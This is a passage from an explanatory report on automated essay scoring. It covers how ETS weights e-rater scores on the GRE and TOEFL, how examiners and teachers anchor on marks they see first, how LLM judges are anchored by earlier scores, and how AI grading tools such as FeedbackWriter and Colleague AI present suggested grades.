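|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
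| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Equal weights are best when the two scorers are equally accurate. The best weight for the weaker engine is 36%, which gives an error of 0.48, but equal weights do almost as well. A testing program can therefore get the weight somewhat wrong and still improve on a single rater. If the weaker engine's weight is above 72%, though, the result is less accurate than the rater's score alone.

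In the early GRE comparison by Monaghan and Bridgeman, combining the human and machine scores did only about two percentage points better than using e-rater as a check. But the comparison used all-human scores as its standard, which makes the result more persuasive than a rise in ordinary retest reliability would be. People's spelling, vocabulary and typical essay length probably vary less from day to day than the quality of their arguments does, so an engine that measures those habits could make scores more repeatable without measuring writing any better.

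Correlations with other tests have a similar weakness. Part of the GRE's verbal section tests vocabulary, and e-rater measures how rare an essay's words are. Adding e-rater's score could therefore raise the correlation with verbal scores without measuring analytical writing any better. Undergraduate grades are a more independent measure, but in ETS's earlier simulation they correlated with GRE writing scores at only about .2, too weakly to distinguish one good scoring method from another.

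### How far the engine can move a score

The discrepancy threshold determines which essays get another reading and also limits the engine's influence. If the testing program averages the two scores only when they are within $t$ points of each other, the engine can move the rater's score by at most $w \times t$, where $w$ is the engine's weight. With equal weights and a half-point threshold, the maximum shift is a quarter of a point. The thresholds that ETS researchers recommended for the older TOEFL tasks, 1.5 points and 1 point, would allow shifts of up to three-quarters and half a point.

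Suppose a program has a one-point threshold and a rater gives two essays a 4. One essay is long and neatly divided into five paragraphs, and the engine gives it 4.8. The other makes its case briefly, and the engine gives it 3.2. If the engine's score is only a check, both candidates get 4. If it counts equally with the rater's, they get 4.4 and 3.6, which round to 4.5 and 3.5, a full point apart.

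A narrower threshold would prevent this, but it would also send more essays to a second rater and lose much of the saving. Giving the engine's score less weight reduces its influence without adding any readings, but loses some of the gain in reliability.

### The case against

The objection to counting the machine's score is that features with little connection to reasoning then affect the result. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) complains that computers judge writing more crudely than people do, citing programs that judge vocabulary by average word length, or the development of ideas by the number and length of sentences in a paragraph. The complaint still applies to the TOEFL's 2026 engine, which uses the number of sentences as a feature for content.

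The objection to averaging human and machine scores seems especially strong for the GRE. According to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), scorers learn to concentrate on an essay's analytical logic more than on spelling, grammar or syntax, and are supposed to count mechanical errors only as far as they make the meaning unclear. E-rater has features for grammar, usage and mechanics, but none that directly measures logic. Averaging the two scores would therefore appear to give mechanics more weight than ETS tells its scorers to give it.

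Ramineni and Williamson's study, as Barkaoui and Woodworth summarise it, found that e-rater was less severe than human raters on language errors. E-rater also seemed to overvalue organisation and development, and occasionally to undervalue content. Averaging in its score would therefore soften the penalty for bad grammar and favour candidates who write long, conventionally organised essays. GRE raters may have punished errors more than their training intended, in which case e-rater's leniency would be a correction, but that would not justify undervaluing content.

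ETS recommends e-rater for essay-length tasks that raters judge on the quality of the writing rather than the correctness of the claims. The GRE essay falls somewhere between the two, because candidates don't need to know particular facts but their reasoning does have to be sound.

Supporters of contributory scoring can reply that a rater's score isn't a pure measure of reasoning either. A rater may be tired or dislike the candidate's opinion, and averaging dilutes such errors. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on why the engine and the rater differ. Averaging in the engine's 4.8 makes the result fairer if the rater underrated the essay, but if the engine gave the 4.8 because of padding, the candidate keeps half of that reward.

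The gap between the machine's and the rater's scores on a single essay doesn't show which score is wrong. The average gap for a group of candidates is better evidence because one-off rater errors largely cancel out. On GRE issue essays written in China, e-rater gave higher scores than the raters did. Compared with using the raters' scores alone, equal weighting would have raised these candidates' average score by half of the average gap, and a 25% weight for e-rater would have raised it by a quarter. Either e-rater was too generous or the raters were collectively too harsh, and ETS couldn't have found out which from extra readings by the same pool of raters.

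### What the GRE does in 2026

ETS does not make clear whether e-rater's score now counts towards the GRE writing score. Its 2025–26 guide says that essay responses are "evaluated on a 6-point holistic scale, including receiving a score from" e-rater, and that candidates get a single writing score. *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* uses the same wording. ETS also says there that every essay is reviewed by content experts and by trained analysts with similarity-detection software. The software compares essays for shared text, so this review is a security measure and doesn't mean that a second person scores each essay.

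Test-preparation companies disagree about whether e-rater's score counts towards the GRE essay result. According to Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?*, ETS averages the human score and e-rater's when they agree very closely, and otherwise replaces e-rater's score with a second rater's. Open Exam Prep says the human score stands alone if the two are within one point. PowerScore, writing about 2015, says the same but gives a half-point limit.

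Magoosh and PowerScore disagree over averaging, but their rules may now give nearly every GRE candidate the same result. Since 22 September 2023 the test has had one 30-minute essay instead of two. If the threshold is still half a point, an equal-weight average is at most a quarter of a point from the rater's whole-number score. Rounding to the nearest half point then gives the rater's score again, except perhaps when the two scores differ by exactly half a point. For example, a 4 from the rater and a 4.4 from e-rater average 4.2, which rounds to 4.

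With a one-point threshold, the 4 and 4.8 in the earlier example would produce a 4.5 with averaging and a 4 without it. A candidate would need to know both the threshold and the arithmetic to know how much e-rater can affect the score.

The loss of the second essay has probably had a larger effect. At least two people contributed to every reported score when there were two essays, but a single rater can decide the score when there is one essay and a machine check. If the old rule and ETS's forecast of second readings for issue essays still applied, about 59% of candidates would have only one rater.

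ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, updated in 2026, puts the reliability of the writing score at .77, based only on the issue essays of people who took the test more than once between July 2022 and June 2025. A standard formula predicts .87 for the average of two equally reliable essays. The typical error in the one-essay score is 0.40 points, so a candidate whose true score is 4 would usually score between about 3.2 and 4.8. ETS puts the typical error in the difference between two candidates' scores at 0.57 points and advises doubling it, so two candidates need to be more than 1.1 points apart before a university can be fairly sure that one writes better.

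ETS also reports that "the two ratings" of the essay agree about 97% of the time and differ by one point about 2% of the time, but it doesn't explain whose ratings these are. Two people scoring separately would be unlikely to agree that often, since pairs of raters on the GMAT gave the same score to fewer than two-thirds of essays. A rater and e-rater would also be unlikely to, given how many second readings ETS expected. The figure may describe the ratings after some part of the adjudication process, but it doesn't show whether the engine's score counts.

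The last use of the machine's score that ETS researchers clearly documented was as a check, which Breyer and colleagues described as the operational method in 2017. They proposed a change, but ETS's public descriptions of the GRE are too vague to show whether it happened.

### The TOEFL before 2026

The TOEFL's use of contributory scoring is better documented. Two people originally rated each extended writing response. Enright and Quinlan's *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners* described a plan for e-rater to provide one of the two ratings on the independent task, the opinion essay. They argued for the plan in four parts, first addressing whether the combined scores were evidence of the writing skills the test was meant to measure.

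ETS later used e-rater with human ratings on the integrated task too, according to ETS's page about the engine. This is harder to reconcile with ETS's advice about suitable tasks. Candidates had to report how a lecture related to a reading passage, so a response could be fluent and well organised and still get the lecture wrong. A human rater would notice the error, but e-rater could detect it only indirectly, for instance through missing vocabulary. The tighter threshold that ETS researchers recommended for this task offered some protection, because a low human score for wrong content was more likely to trigger a second human reading.

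According to ETS's TOEFL leaflet *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), the engine and a person both evaluated every response in live scoring at the time, and a second person scored it if the two disagreed. ETS also promised regular reviews for fairness and drift.

### The TOEFL since 21 January 2026

ETS redesigned the test for January 2026. Its market research in 2020 and 2021, with nearly 250 institutions and other score users and 7,200 test takers, had found demand for an affordable test that was easy to access. The design requirements included completing automated scoring and delivering the score report within 72 hours. ETS now reports scores from 1 to 6 in half-point steps and will print a comparable score on the old 0–120 scale for two years.

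Who scores the writing is less clear. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), its AI engine scores writing and speaking, while people provide the scores that train the engine and "oversight to ensure the accuracy and reliability" of the results. But Manna and colleagues write in the technical manual that ETS evaluates the email and academic discussion responses with engines "as well as human scoring".

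The manual contains passages that support each interpretation:

| Passage in the manual | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| ETS uses engines "as well as human scoring" for the extended writing tasks | A person may score every response |
| ETS's scoring platform sends responses to several independent raters, and more than one rater scores each test taker's responses | People score a great deal, though not necessarily every response |
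| Human raters provide scores when the engine lacks confidence or runs into difficulty | People score only some responses |
| Certified raters regularly review a random sample of responses | People review only some responses |

The second passage is weaker evidence than it looks. Each candidate gives two extended written responses and eleven spoken ones, so several raters could share them without any one rater scoring them all. The passage also comes from a list of safeguards that Manna and colleagues describe as similar to those for other ETS language tests.

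The 2026 TOEFL is probably a machine-first test, in which the engine scores every response and people score only a random sample and the responses on which the engine lacks confidence. If a person still scored every response, raters would have little reason to step in when the engine lacked confidence, because a human score would already exist. A random sample would also add little, except as a check on the raters. But ETS hasn't plainly said that the test works this way, and its manual could also describe a mixture in which people score a larger share.

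ETS's own figures give a rough idea of how a change like this would affect accuracy. Two people and the engine scored a random sample of 1,914 writing responses. The two people's scores correlated at .85, and the engine's scores correlated at .86 with the average of the two. As in the Hewlett competition, the engine was compared with an average, which is easier to match than one person's score. Its correlation with a single rater would be about .83.

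The same two figures give an estimate of how closely each scoring arrangement would follow the true score. The estimate assumes that the engine and a rater make independent errors, that their scores have the same spread, and that no one adjudicates the differences.

| How the program scores a response | Correlation with the true score | Share of the variation in true scores explained |
|---|---|---|
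| Engine alone | .90 | 80% |
| One rater | .92 | 85% |
| One rater and the engine, averaged | .95 | 91% |
| Two raters, averaged | .96 | 92% |

By this estimate, a rater and the engine together do nearly as well as two raters, which is a good argument for the contributory arrangement the TOEFL used before 2026. The engine alone does slightly worse than a single rater, though human scores on the responses that are difficult for the engine would make up some of the difference. The estimate doesn't account for habits the raters share. Because it is based on correlations, it also wouldn't detect an engine that was too generous to everyone, or modestly too generous to one group.

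Engine errors affect the reported writing score even less. The section has 20 raw points. Ten come from questions in which candidates build a sentence, which have right and wrong answers and so need no rater or engine. The email and the discussion post are worth up to five points each, so at most half of the raw points depend on judging someone's writing. The 21 possible totals, from 0 to 20, are converted to 11 reported scores. If the bands were evenly spaced, an engine error of one point on one response would change the reported writing score by half a band about half the time.

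The larger change would be in which errors ETS can find. Under the 2024 process, a person read every response, so a reader could still disagree with a score that the engine got wrong with high confidence. If people now score only the responses for which the engine has low confidence, a high-confidence mistake reaches the score report unless the response falls in the random sample. ETS can use that sample to estimate how often such mistakes occur and to improve the next version of the engine, but most of the affected candidates would already have their scores.

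## What happens to graders' scores when they see another score first?

Examiners who can see another examiner's mark tend to give one close to it. Most of the evidence comes from English school exams, where researchers have compared sighted marking, in which the second examiner can see the first one's marks and comments, with blind marking, in which the researchers remove them first. There are fewer experiments on machine scores, and they are more recent.

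### Seeing a colleague's mark

Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 exam scripts. Half still carried the original marks and comments, and half were clean. According to Ofqual, the new marks differed from the original marks by an average of 5.51 on the clean scripts and 2.74 on the scripts with visible marks. But the two groups contained different scripts, so those with visible marks might have been easier to agree on.

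Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, used scripts from two GCSE exams, which students in England usually take at 16. For each subject, two experienced examiners shared 200 scripts. Each marked 100 blind and the other 100 sighted, so every script got one blind and one sighted mark. Two less senior examiners also marked the scripts blind.

| Exam | Average gap from the original mark, blind | Average gap, sighted | Reduction |
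|---|---|---|---|
| O-level essays (Murphy) | 5.51 | 2.74 | 50% |
| GCSE English, out of 40 (Vidal Rodeiro) | 5.64 | 1.84 | 67% |
| GCSE Classical Greek, out of 60 (Vidal Rodeiro) | 1.97 | 0.67 | 66% |

In the earlier model, a rater who has seen another score moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it. These figures imply that $w$ is about a half in Murphy's study and two-thirds in Vidal Rodeiro's.

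Because the gaps were smaller, far fewer scripts got another reading. In English, the principal examiner re-marked any script on which the two marks differed by more than four. That happened on 51.5% of scripts when the experienced examiners marked blind, and on 11.5% when they could see the original marks. The experienced examiners were also more lenient when marking blind, giving on average 3.2 marks more than the original examiners, compared with 0.7 more when they could see the original marks.

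As far as these data can show, the sighted marks were no less accurate than the blind ones. In English, the less senior examiners' blind marks, which serve as an independent standard, correlated at .68 with the experienced examiners' blind marks, .70 with the original marks and .74 with the sighted marks. An average of the original marks and the experienced examiners' blind marks would have correlated at about .75. The sighted marks were therefore about as good as an average of two marks, but they did not give the exam board a separate opinion on whether the original was right.

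The examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without annotations, although some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster.

AQA's 2005 study measured how much a second mark helped when the second examiner could see the first mark and when they could not. Sixty-seven examiners each marked 100 scripts in either GCSE English or AS-level Business Studies. Some worked in pairs in which the second examiner saw the first one's marks, and others marked clean copies. The researchers then compared single marks and pair averages with the marks of a senior examiner who had worked blind.

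| How the pairs worked | English: how much closer the average was (out of 54) | Business Studies (out of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, paired at random | 0.8 marks | 0.7 marks |
| Blind, paired by past performance | 0.6 marks | 0.6 marks |
| Sighted, paired by past performance | 0.4 marks | No gain |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because AQA chose the pairs in the same way. When the second marker could see the first mark, the benefit of second marking fell by a third in English and disappeared in Business Studies. The Business Studies result may have another cause. The sighted group there was much more generous than the senior examiner, averaging 28.2 marks against 22.8, and averaging two marks doesn't correct for generosity that both markers share.

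Senior examiners may also be influenced by scores they see first. One senior English examiner marked scripts that already carried two assistants' marks, which averaged 32.4 and 32.5. His own marks averaged 33.6, while a senior examiner who marked the same scripts blind averaged 35.1. With only one examiner in each condition, the gap could be due to a difference between the two people.

Seeing earlier marks also affects the supervision of examiners. Ofqual describes a 2012 study by Billington of two ways of monitoring examiners during live marking. In one, senior examiners checked scripts with the original marks visible. In the other, examiners marked clean scripts for which the correct mark had already been settled. Showing senior examiners the original marks appeared to make the examiners they were monitoring look more accurate than they were.

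### Why the second mark moves

Anchoring, the influence of a number people have already seen on their later estimates, can occur even when the number is irrelevant. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The average estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

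An examiner's mark is different because it gives information about the script, so moving towards it is partly sensible. Murphy and Vidal Rodeiro also left the first examiner's comments on the sighted scripts. A comment can point out a strength the second examiner would have missed, or draw attention away from something the first examiner missed. The 50% to 67% in the table therefore reflects the combined effect of the mark and the comments. A machine score shown without an explanation would give the second examiner only a number.

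*Examiners annotations practice and purpose* cites Laming's 2004 suggestion that earlier annotations sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. English essays leave more room for doubt than Classical Greek answers, and the English marks did move further, by 3.8 marks out of 40 against 1.3 out of 60. But in both subjects the gap between the examiners' marks shrank by about two-thirds. Uncertainty may therefore determine how far apart two examiners start, but not what share of that gap the second examiner closes.

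In Ofqual's 2015 study of challenged results, examiners had to leave a mark alone if they could justify it. Yet in one of the three exams, their marks varied around the originals only about a quarter less than when the same examiners marked clean copies (a standard deviation of 2.66 marks against 3.59). The original marks influenced examiners much less than in the earlier studies, perhaps because examiners expect to find mistakes in a script whose result someone has challenged.

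Individual examiners also differed in how they understood the job. Of the 31 who answered a questionnaire, 17 agreed that they were mainly looking to confirm the original marks, seven disagreed and seven were undecided. The value of $w$ probably varies widely among the examiners in a group, which a single value for the group doesn't show.

### A wrong grade labelled "AI" or "colleague"

The studies above all used marks from people. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers treat a wrong grade differently when they think it comes from a machine. In an online survey of 1,339 working teachers in Greece, each teacher saw a student's five answers in the teacher's own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, along with a list showing which were right and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers then entered the grade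 they thought the work deserved.

The researchers had made up the proposed grade of 5, and it was always wrong. In half of the cases four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was harsh; in the rest only one was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was lenient. The survey software also randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an algorithm.

The outcome was how far the teacher's grade was from the correct one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off, and one who ignored it and followed the list would be right.

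| Proposed 5 is | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (correct grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (correct grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh grades, the AI label left an error about 22% larger (0.30 points on a base of 1.38), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The finding held in several other checks, such as moving the "correct" grade up or down by a point, but its size is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

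The AI label made no statistically significant difference to lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A separate test on all the teachers together gives better evidence that direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

An AI that grades too harshly is a realistic case, as GPT-4o's low scores for American students' essays showed.

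Among harsh grades, the label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those who taught humanities, and those who considered themselves good with technology. The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences may be smaller than they look.

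### Why the label might matter

After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader on its ability, good intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on whether they could understand the reasons for its grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate factor. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who thought the grader able usually thought it responsible too.

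The paper's explanation is that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent, so teachers leave the grade alone. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether or not the grade was harsh, though the gap was smaller when it was. If the AI label lowered these ratings, the 0.218 can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader lower kept more of its error. That is the opposite of the explanation, unless the statistical controls reversed the comparison.

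The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had just left a harsh 5 nearly unchanged had a reason to describe its source as competent. The researchers call the mediation results suggestive and not fully causal.

The results for lenient grades are more consistent. All five ratings had a negative indirect effect, meaning that teachers thought less of the AI and corrected its lenient grades more. But the label had no significant overall effect on these grades, so the difference that the ratings partly explain may not exist.

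### What the Greek study can and can't show

The Greek study compared two labels, but every teacher saw a proposed grade, so no group graded the work unaided. On average, teachers finished between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the correct grade, about half of the 3-point error in the proposed grade. Some of that distance would probably have been there without any proposed grade. Several teachers told the researchers that they take a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account, and such a teacher might give weak work a 4 without having seen a proposed 5.

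The task was also easier to check than an essay. Teachers could work out the correct grade from a list of right and wrong answers, which essay raters don't have, so the experiment tested how willing they were to overrule a grade they could see was wrong. If people rely more on advice when they are unsure, a machine score could influence essay raters more than it influenced these teachers. The larger effect among humanities teachers is consistent with this. However, testing programs train and monitor their raters, while these teachers spent a median of seven minutes on an anonymous survey with no consequences for a student.

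The headline of Monash University's news release about the research, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes beyond the results. The teachers rated the AI less favourably than a colleague, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. They corrected the AI's error less than a colleague's only when the grade was too harsh. Teachers can therefore distrust a machine in general and still accept its judgement on a particular grade.

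### Experiments with an unaided baseline

Two registered trials have the comparison group that the Greek study lacked. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan for about 1,500 teachers to grade several short pieces of work. For each piece, the software gives the teacher no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong, so the trial can separate a useful pull towards correct grades from a harmful pull towards wrong ones. It also measures whether teachers' grades become more alike, as they should if everyone moves towards the same number. The trial was due to end in January 2026.

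Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a larger trial in which 3,000 teachers each mark one handwritten script. A third work without AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and the rest have an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers also vary the student's name at random to test whether AI support reduces or increases bias. The trial was due to end in July 2026. Teachers may ignore the assistant or never ask it for a grade, so the trial tests the effect of having access to one rather than the effect of showing everyone a score.

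Neither trial appears to have published results yet. When Monash University publicised the Greek study, it described research on whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' biases as a future project.

The closest completed experiment on experts comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on display. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

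Researchers who study advice call the share $w$ the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In their own experiment, they fitted a statistical model to the estimates and found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

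The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI, but wrong AI estimates overturned initially correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time, while those with more experience or more confidence in their unaided judgments relied on it less. The effect of the time limit is worrying for essay scoring, because raters often work quickly through long batches.

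Everyone worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second, and no one did both rounds alone. People don't give identical estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to go in the AI's direction.

Few if any controlled experiments seem to have shown trained essay raters a machine score. This is a large gap, because testing programs would be asking these raters to resist the score's influence. Predictions about them have to combine the exam studies, in which trained examiners saw a colleague's marks and reasons, with the Greek study, in which teachers saw a number labeled as a machine's. Both suggest that a displayed score would influence a rater, but neither shows how much.

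### Language models are pulled too

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score affects the grades given by language models, which a testing program might use as second scorers. Eight models graded 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers chose texts of moderate to good quality, all written by another AI, with five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The models graded every text in three versions: with no extra information, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

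The earlier score was a random number below 4, the mark at which a text counted as acceptable, but the models weren't told it was random. The table compares the version that included the earlier score with the one without extra information.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
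| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than chance would explain for seven of the eight models, though two of these drops were tiny. The two increases in acceptance were within the range of chance. Bigger models were not consistently more resistant, and the two largest drops were in commercial models.

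An earlier score affects GPT-4.1 differently from how it affects people. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the note about an earlier attempt markedly changed the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible score, but changing the earlier score within the range below 4 made little further difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to the presence of a low earlier score than to its exact value, so a fixed share $w$ would describe its behavior badly. The note also contained an attempt number, which may have had its own effect.

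Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor telling it to disregard the note reduced the overall effect on scores, although the researchers tried these remedies with only one model on one task. In a separate test on company data that people had already sorted into categories, showing the judge a wrong earlier label changed 10% of its correct decisions to that label.

The study didn't use student essays, and newer models have replaced the commercial ones it tested. It also couldn't show whether seeing a high score raises later scores, because the earlier scores were all low. But scores for creative writing fell by an average of 0.28 points, close to the drops for summaries and factual answers, so there is little reason to expect essays to be unaffected.

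A testing program that uses a language model as its second scorer should therefore send it the essay and the rubric without the rater's score. A score could still reach the model by accident, such as when the program sends the essay's whole record or scores a revised essay in the same conversation as the first draft. Feature-based engines such as e-rater don't have this weakness because they calculate a score from the text and don't take another score as input. If a teacher tells a chatbot that an essay got a 3 and asks whether that is right, the chatbot's agreement is poor evidence that it would have given the essay a 3 on its own.

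## Can a tool that proposes grades leave the teacher's judgment intact?

Grading tools usually show the machine's suggested score before the teacher has judged the essay. How much this sways the teacher probably depends on how the tool presents the suggestion and how much work it takes to disagree.

### How the tools present a grade

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a research tool from the University of Michigan that has most of the elements common to tools that propose grades. The instructor supplies a rubric split into separate items, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each item, GPT-4o picks out the relevant sentences, marks the item as met or missing and drafts a comment. The grader then sees the essay with those sentences highlighted, beside the list of marked items. One click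 inserts the drafted comment or a stock comment from an earlier semester. The boxes for the final comments and the score start empty, to discourage over-reliance on the model.

Colleague AI, a platform for schools, gives each piece of work a score and comments. Students can start the grading themselves, so a machine score may exist before the teacher has read the work.

| What the tool shows | How it can affect the grader | Blind double-scoring |
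|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentences | The grader may skim the rest of the essay | Each scorer looks for the evidence separately |
| Rubric items already marked | Keeping a judgment takes no action; changing one takes a click and a reason | The rater starts from a blank scale |
| A score with a rationale | The number is an anchor, and the rationale supplies arguments for it | The rater never sees the number before scoring |
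| A comment to insert with one click | Accepting is quicker than writing a different comment | The rater never sees the other scorer's comments |

A tool that leaves the score box empty can still influence the grader's score. In FeedbackWriter, the graders worked out scores from rubric items that the software had already filled in.

### FeedbackWriter in an economics course

Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter between January and April 2025 in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote two essays and revised each after getting comments. The researchers randomly assigned each assistant to use FeedbackWriter for one essay assignment and a version with the same layout but no AI suggestions for the other.

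The assistants kept 88.7% of the software's rubric judgments. Of the 6,121 comments they wrote with the tool, 51% began as AI suggestions and 22% as stock comments. They edited 806 comments after inserting them.

Michigan Engineering's news release *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) says the assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgments. The logs show only that they did not change those judgments. In interviews, the assistants said they judged each item before checking the AI's answer, but the logs can't confirm this because FeedbackWriter didn't have them enter their own answers first. Assistants who helped with the design had asked to make their own judgments before reading any suggestions.

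Another part of the study gives a rough idea of how many of the model's mistakes the assistants missed. A human expert spent more than 13 hours marking 60 of the essays item by item, and GPT-4o differed from the expert on 15.4% of the 2,100 judgments. The assistants changed only 11.3% of the model's judgments. If the model was equally accurate on the essays they graded, and all their changes were right, they left about a quarter of its mistakes in place. The share may be larger, because the paper also reports an average of 2.83 changes per essay, which is only about 8% of the roughly 35 items. But some of the disagreements may not be mistakes, since the expert may have read the rubric differently from the course staff.

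Assistants changed between four and five judgments per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics for the second assignment. But different assistants were using the AI version by then, and the researchers report the model's accuracy only for the two assignments combined, so less careful checking could also explain part of the drop.

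Assistants also gave more similar scores when they used FeedbackWriter. They may have applied the rubric better, but they would also agree more if they all moved towards the software's judgments. Suppose an essay deserves 76%, and two assistants working alone would give it 70% and 82%. If the software's judgments add up to 60% and each assistant moves halfway towards that, they give 65% and 71%. The gap between them falls from 12 points to 6, but their average error grows from 6 points to 8.

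The trial can't show which happened, because it did not test the accuracy of the assistants' grades. Its main result is that students' revisions scored about 5 percentage points higher after AI-assisted comments. GPT-4o scored the revisions using the same method as FeedbackWriter, so students whose comments reflected the model's reading of the rubric had an advantage. Lu and colleagues chose the model partly because the assistants' own scores varied so much. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people graded without knowing which comments each student had received.

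When the model made mistakes, it was usually too strict, which several assistants preferred. One said of a lenient model, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." But the Greek teachers in the earlier experiment corrected a harsh grade less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, so strict mistakes aren't necessarily safer.

### Colleague AI in 33 classrooms

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who used Colleague AI with their own classes. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the software graded 92% of submissions in the typical classroom.

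The teachers liked the written comments better than the scores. A marine biology teacher's assessment was worth 10 points, but the tool scored some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. The 13 teachers who answered the survey disagreed even about the comments: 57% found them clear and useful to someone, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them wrong or misleading.

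Teachers can easily catch a score given out of the wrong total, but a plausible 7 for work that deserves an 8 is much harder to notice. Tian and colleagues don't report how often teachers changed a score or by how much. As in the Greek experiment, the teachers may have distrusted the machine and still followed some of its scores.

Students added to the pressure. Some asked an English teacher why their feedback was so positive when their score was low, and whether the grade was accurate. A teacher who changes a score the student has already seen may have to defend the change as well as the grade.

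### Asking people to check only the doubtful parts

Checking every suggestion takes time, so some researchers propose that people check only the judgments a model often gets wrong. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) tested the basis for this proposal on 92 exam answers from a software design course, each a diagram of a system's parts and the links between them. Three teaching assistants divided up the diagrams and scored each on 40 criteria, and six language models scored them separately. Because the assistants had not seen the models' scores, the agreement figures are more trustworthy than FeedbackWriter's 88.7%.

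The best model matched the assistants on 88.6% of the criteria. Across the models, accuracy was 97.5% for judging whether a required part was present, but only about 55% to 60% on criteria about a part that came late in the exam question. The proposal is to accept the model's scores on the easy criteria and send the error-prone ones to an assistant.

This would save work, but about one in 40 of the easy judgments would still differ from an assistant's, and nobody would check them. Showing the assistant the model's answer could do the most harm on the hard criteria, where the model is often wrong. An assistant would do better to score those criteria without seeing the model's answer.

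Showing only a total would hide many of the errors, because points wrongly given and points wrongly withheld partly cancel out. The best model disagreed with the assistants on about 4.6 criteria per diagram, but its total was off by an average of 3.2 points out of 40.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose a similar system, in which a model grades each exam, a further step compares answers across students and flags doubtful scores, and the instructor approves or changes them. They tested the model's scores on about 28 exams but did not test the instructor's review. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to be more generous with partial credit reduced its average error on the exam total from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from .58 to .34, though some of that drop could be chance with so few exams.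 The score a teacher starts from can therefore depend on an instruction the teacher never sees.

### Four ways to limit the pull

Few if any published experiments seem to compare ways of protecting a grader's judgment from a machine's suggestion, so the evidence for each method comes from related research.

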